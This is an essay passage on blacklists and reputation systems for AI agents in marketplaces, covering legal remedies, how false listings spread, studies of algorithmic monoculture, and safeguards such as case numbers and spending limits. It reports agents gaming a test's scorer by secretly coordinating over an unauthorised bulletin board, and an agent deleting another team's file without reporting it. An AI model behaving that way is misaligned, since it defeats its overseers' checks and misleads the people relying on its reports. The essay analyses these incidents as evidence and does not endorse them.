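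The sole trader had the stronger right but did not win his case. Square gave the ombudsman some of its evidence in confidence, and the ombudsman accepted that Square had reasonable grounds for the entry and owed the trader no explanation. Worldpay, however, removed the company's entry soon after the company complained, and the ombudsman told Worldpay to pay the company £500. Businesses need to know that an entry exists before they can challenge it, but evidence they cannot see is still hard to rebut.

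Britain's response to the construction scandal was narrower. *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* forbids anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a list of union members or activists meant to help employers discriminate against them. Workers who lose a job or an offer because of such a list can complain to an employment tribunal, according to Employment Cases Update. In an unfair-dismissal case, if the facts suggest that the employer relied on such a list, the employer has to prove that it did not.

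These rules would cover most of Kerr's files, but not a list of people who had raised safety concerns without any union involvement. Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections* describes an extension, expected in 2027, to lists created by predictive technology and to lists compiled for another reason but used by employers to discriminate. The rules protect only human workers, so they do not help an operator whose agent is on a list of bad sellers.

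An AI agent has none of these rights. It cannot sue, demand a copy of its record or complain to an ombudsman, and the law does not recognise any injury to it when others refuse to deal with it. Only the person or company behind it can act, and must identify itself to do so. When the ICO wrote to construction workers in 2013, it asked them for identification before checking whether an entry was about them. An operator known only by a payment address would likewise have to give up its anonymity to challenge a false listing.

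An operator disputing a false complaint about its agent would also need someone to challenge. The restaurant could sue a bank and Mastercard, and the sole trader knew which company had his data. On an open registry like ERC-8004, an anonymous account may have written the complaint, and no company can delete it. The operator can attach a reply, but buyers may not read it.

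## How one exclusion spreads across connected agent systems

A restaurant in Colorado lost its Discover account because of an entry on Mastercard's list, although it had never had trouble with Discover cards. Systems that serve AI agents could pass on a mistake in the same way, and software could make each decision to exclude an agent within seconds.

In an invented example, an honest AI agent sells contract summaries, and one morning a network fault stops its deliveries for an hour. Forty buyers ask for refunds. The marketplace's fraud software flags the seller for "suspected non-delivery". That night a public registry copies the flag, but its form has no entry for suspicion, so it records "fraud". A payment company checks the registry the next day and freezes the agent's account. The agent can't pay its hosting company, which switches it off. Buyers' agents with open orders get no answer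 and report that the seller has disappeared.

A second marketplace now looks up the seller and finds a fraud entry, a frozen account, a cancelled hosting contract and a dozen failed orders. It counts these as four separate reasons to refuse the seller, although all four resulted from the same network fault.

### Why deleting the entry may not help

Suppose the first marketplace discovers its mistake and deletes the flag. The registry copied the flag without keeping a link to the original, so its entry stays until somebody there changes it. The payment company acted on the registry's entry and has no reason to look again. On a blockchain registry like ERC-8004, even a withdrawn rating remains visible.

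The reports of failed orders are even harder to remove because they are true. The seller did disappear, though only because other companies had cut it off. The first marketplace could even flag the agent again because of its own earlier mistake, if it finds the fraud entry in the registry during a routine check of its sellers.

Copies may also be in places nobody thinks to check, such as AI agents' memories or their messages to one another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a test, but used a bulletin board without permission to exchange over 70,000 messages. They were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. A warning about a seller could spread the same way, and anyone trying to correct it would not know which agents had read it.

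### How many honest agents a list shuts out

Suppose 10,000 agents are trading and 2% of them, or 200, are cheats. A blacklist includes 90% of the cheats, which is 180. It also wrongly includes 1% of the 9,800 honest agents, which is 98. Of the 278 agents on the list, about 35% are honest.

The list wrongly includes only 1% of honest agents, but there are so many honest agents that they make up a third of it. That share grows as cheating becomes rarer. If only 0.5% of agents cheated, the list would contain 45 cheats and about 100 honest agents.

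Now suppose every agent trades in 20 markets, and each market makes these errors independently. The table shows how many agents would be excluded from all 20.

| How the markets use listings | Honest agents shut out everywhere (of 9,800) | Cheats shut out everywhere (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Each market uses only its own list | Almost certainly none | 24 |
| All markets use one common list | 98 | 180 |
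| Every market copies every other's listings | 1,785 | 200 |
| All refuse an agent once three markets have listed it independently | 10 | 200 |

With separate lists, an honest agent is shut out everywhere only if all 20 markets make the same mistake. With one common list, a single mistake is enough, so 1% of honest agents are shut out. If every market copies every other, each honest agent faces 20 chances of a mistake, and the share shut out is

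1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Copying catches every cheat, but nine out of ten agents it shuts out are honest.

The first row shows why markets share lists, since 176 of the 200 cheats can still sell somewhere when each market relies on its own. Waiting for three independent listings works much better than the other rules in this example, though it would miss a cheat that steals once in one market and leaves. It also fails if markets can't tell a copied listing from an original, because one listing and two copies would look like three independent listings.

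The same confusion misleads a buyer that weighs the evidence carefully. A cheat is 90 times as likely as an honest agent to be on a market's list, so after k independent listings the odds that an agent is a cheat are

(0.02 / 0.98) × 90ᵏ

If a seller has one blacklist listing, the chance that it is dishonest is 65%. A second, independent listing raises that chance to 99.4%, but a copy of the first listing leaves it at 65%. A buyer's agent that mistakes the copy for an independent listing will be almost certain that the seller is dishonest, even though there is roughly a one in three chance that it is honest.

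### When separate decisions make the same mistake

The table is based on the assumption that markets judge independently unless they copy one another. Research on hiring suggests that even markets that don't copy may not judge independently, because many firms use the same or similar software.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms sharing one algorithm can end up with weaker employees than if each had used its own, less accurate method. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole crop if everyone plants the same variety. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), Creel and Hellman (2022) used the term "algorithmic leviathan" for automated systems that make uniform judgments across much of a sector. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that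 different algorithms can reject the same people even if they share only some components.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later studied about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers. The employers all used software from pymetrics that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The software rejected an average of 41.8% of applications. If its decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which was also more than chance would produce.

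The researchers then had the software score a sample of applicants for jobs they had not applied for. An applicant had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even the least successful person in the sample would have passed at 52 of the 495 models. An AI agent in that position could keep applying, since an extra application takes it almost no effort, but this would fail if the markets were copying one another.

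Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

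Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate good reasons for agreement between models from bad ones. They had ten language models from different companies choose between pairs of job candidates, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the other one. Random choices would exclude about 1% of candidates. The raw models excluded 5.6%, and the versions trained further to act as assistants excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came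 from greater agreement about factors such as skills and degree subjects. But the trained models also shared a bias against older people, and excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

A marketplace that asks a second company's model to review a suspicious seller may therefore get the same mistake twice. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about particular individuals, so a second opinion still has some value.

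All these studies measure how often separate decisions agree. They don't track a listing from one system to another, so they are evidence of shared mistakes, not of the chain of copies in the example. The restaurant's case documents such a chain, but among human firms.

### Whether shared judgments exclude more people

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though sharing an algorithm changes which ten. Even when firms share an algorithm, a candidate whom the first firm ranks second may be the best one left when the next firm chooses.

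They accept that the answer changes if every firm hires anybody above a fixed score, which is much closer to how a blacklist works. The listed seller stays excluded however busy its competitors are and however many orders are waiting.

Their argument does apply to the buyers, whose orders can go to another honest seller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the kind of hiring market it models, a shared algorithm seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. But this also means that total sales could look healthy even after a few honest operators had lost everything. In the first section's example, an honest seller's future trade is worth 38. If 20 markets each supply an equal part of it, the seller loses 1.9 from a false listing in one market, but all 38 if the other markets copy the listing.

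Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more convincing: a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones would together. They suggest combining several algorithms into one, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Waiting for three independent listings before excluding an agent is a simple version of the same idea. But if the markets share most of their mistakes, the number of honest agents shut out could be closer to 98 than to 10.

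### Refusing every agent that runs on a model

A marketplace could also blacklist a model instead of an agent. Agents that run on the same model share its faults, and these vary widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal, the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

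These rates are useful to a buyer who knows nothing about a seller except its model, because an agent that fakes its way past a test could do the same on 600 contracts. But the scenarios measure shortcuts that a model takes by itself, not an operator's plan to rob customers, and operators can add checks that catch some of these shortcuts. The figures are also rough. Faisal estimates 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It warns that its rates are lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases.

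Banning all of a developer's models would be even cruder, because models from the same developer can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

A ban on one model stops every honest operator who uses it, much as a medieval court seized a merchant's goods for his neighbour's debt. It also stops services that depend on those operators. Suppose one service in ten runs on the banned model, and a typical job passes through five services chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them uses the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a seller that does not use the model itself could still lose about two fifths of its jobs because its suppliers do.

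Such a ban is also easy to evade, since buyers mostly have to believe what a seller tells them about its model. Dishonest operators would name a different model, so the ban would drive customers away only from operators who admitted using the banned one. A ban based on one test can also make other problems worse. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheated less. If everybody moved to the two or three models with the lowest cheating rates, more agents would also make the same mistakes.

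It seems better to use a model's record to decide how closely to check its work. A buyer could test more of the summaries from a seller whose model often cheats, and start with a smaller order. The operator could avoid the extra checks by switching to a model with a better record, which is what the buyer wants.

### Slowing the spread

A market's rules can determine whether a shared mistake lasts. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the choices of language models. The models showed extreme agreement on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part.

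In the invented example, a case number would have prevented much of the damage. If the first marketplace had attached one to its flag, and every company that acted on the flag had passed it on, the second marketplace would have seen that its four reasons came from one case. The hosting company would also have had to show the number to buyers' agents that tried to connect, so that they didn't report a new offence. But a case number can reveal who complained, and a small buyer may not complain if its supplier can identify it. The marketplace can withhold the buyer's name, but then other markets can't check whether three cases came from three customers or from one competitor with three accounts.

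A case number also lets the marketplace correct an entry after others have copied it. The marketplace can send a cancellation to everyone who has a copy, signed so that a cheat can't forge one. Each company then has to delete its copy and undo what it did because of the entry, for example by unfreezing an account or restoring a service. Undoing those actions is harder than deleting the copy, because the company needs a record of every decision it based on the entry. Keeping that record is extra work that brings the company little benefit, so the rules for using the list would probably have to require it.

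Instead of keeping copies, companies could look up the original entry before each decision, as mail servers do with email blocklists. A deletion would then take effect almost at once. But the marketplace would learn who was about to buy from whom, and if its server failed, buyers would have to choose between trusting every seller and refusing them all.

Expiry dates limit the harm from mistakes that nobody corrects. They don't have to weaken deterrence much. In the first section's example, a seller that steals 30 and is then shut out for n jobs loses

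38 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

This exceeds 30 once n reaches 31, the same number of unpaid jobs that newcomers had to work when names were free. A longer exclusion doesn't deter that theft any further, but it does keep a known thief away from customers. For a theft of 5, three jobs are enough. Companies that copy an entry also have to copy its expiry date. If each company starts its own 90-day count, an entry copied on day 89 can last 179 days.

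A stated reason would have helped the seller in the example too. "Forty refunds requested within one hour" could indicate a malfunction as easily as fraud, and a payment company that read it might have asked a question before freezing the account. But precise reasons also help thieves avoid detection, since one who learns that forty refunds in an hour set off the alarm can keep to thirty. A marketplace may therefore want to give the full evidence to the accused operator and only the type of offence to everyone else. An accused thief would still learn from the evidence what set off the alarm.

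Markets could also treat a listing as information and decide for themselves whether to exclude the agent. This protects honest agents best when someone investigates, but separate investigations are expensive. If 20 markets each reviewed the same 278 listed agents, they would carry out 5,560 reviews instead of 278. Competition may encourage some markets to investigate anyway, because a listed but honest seller will work for less. Employers have a similar incentive to interview different people, because many interviews are wasted when they all interview the same top candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines whether firms' efforts to avoid this make their decisions less alike.

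AI agents may be slow to take that opportunity, though. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas people learned to differ. Operators may have to tell their agents to look into a listing before acting on it.

A spending limit is gentler than a ban and doesn't need a quick verdict. Suppose each of the 278 listed agents may hold no more than $10 of customers' money while somebody reviews its case. The 180 cheats could then steal at most $1,800 before buyers noticed, and the 98 honest agents could keep working. The law firm's 600 contracts cost $30, so a seller under the limit could still summarise them in three batches of 200, with the law firm checking each batch before paying for the next. This slows the job down, and the law firm would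 still pay for a cheap model's summaries if they passed the check. The limit also has to cover all markets together. If 20 markets each allowed $10, one cheat could take $200.
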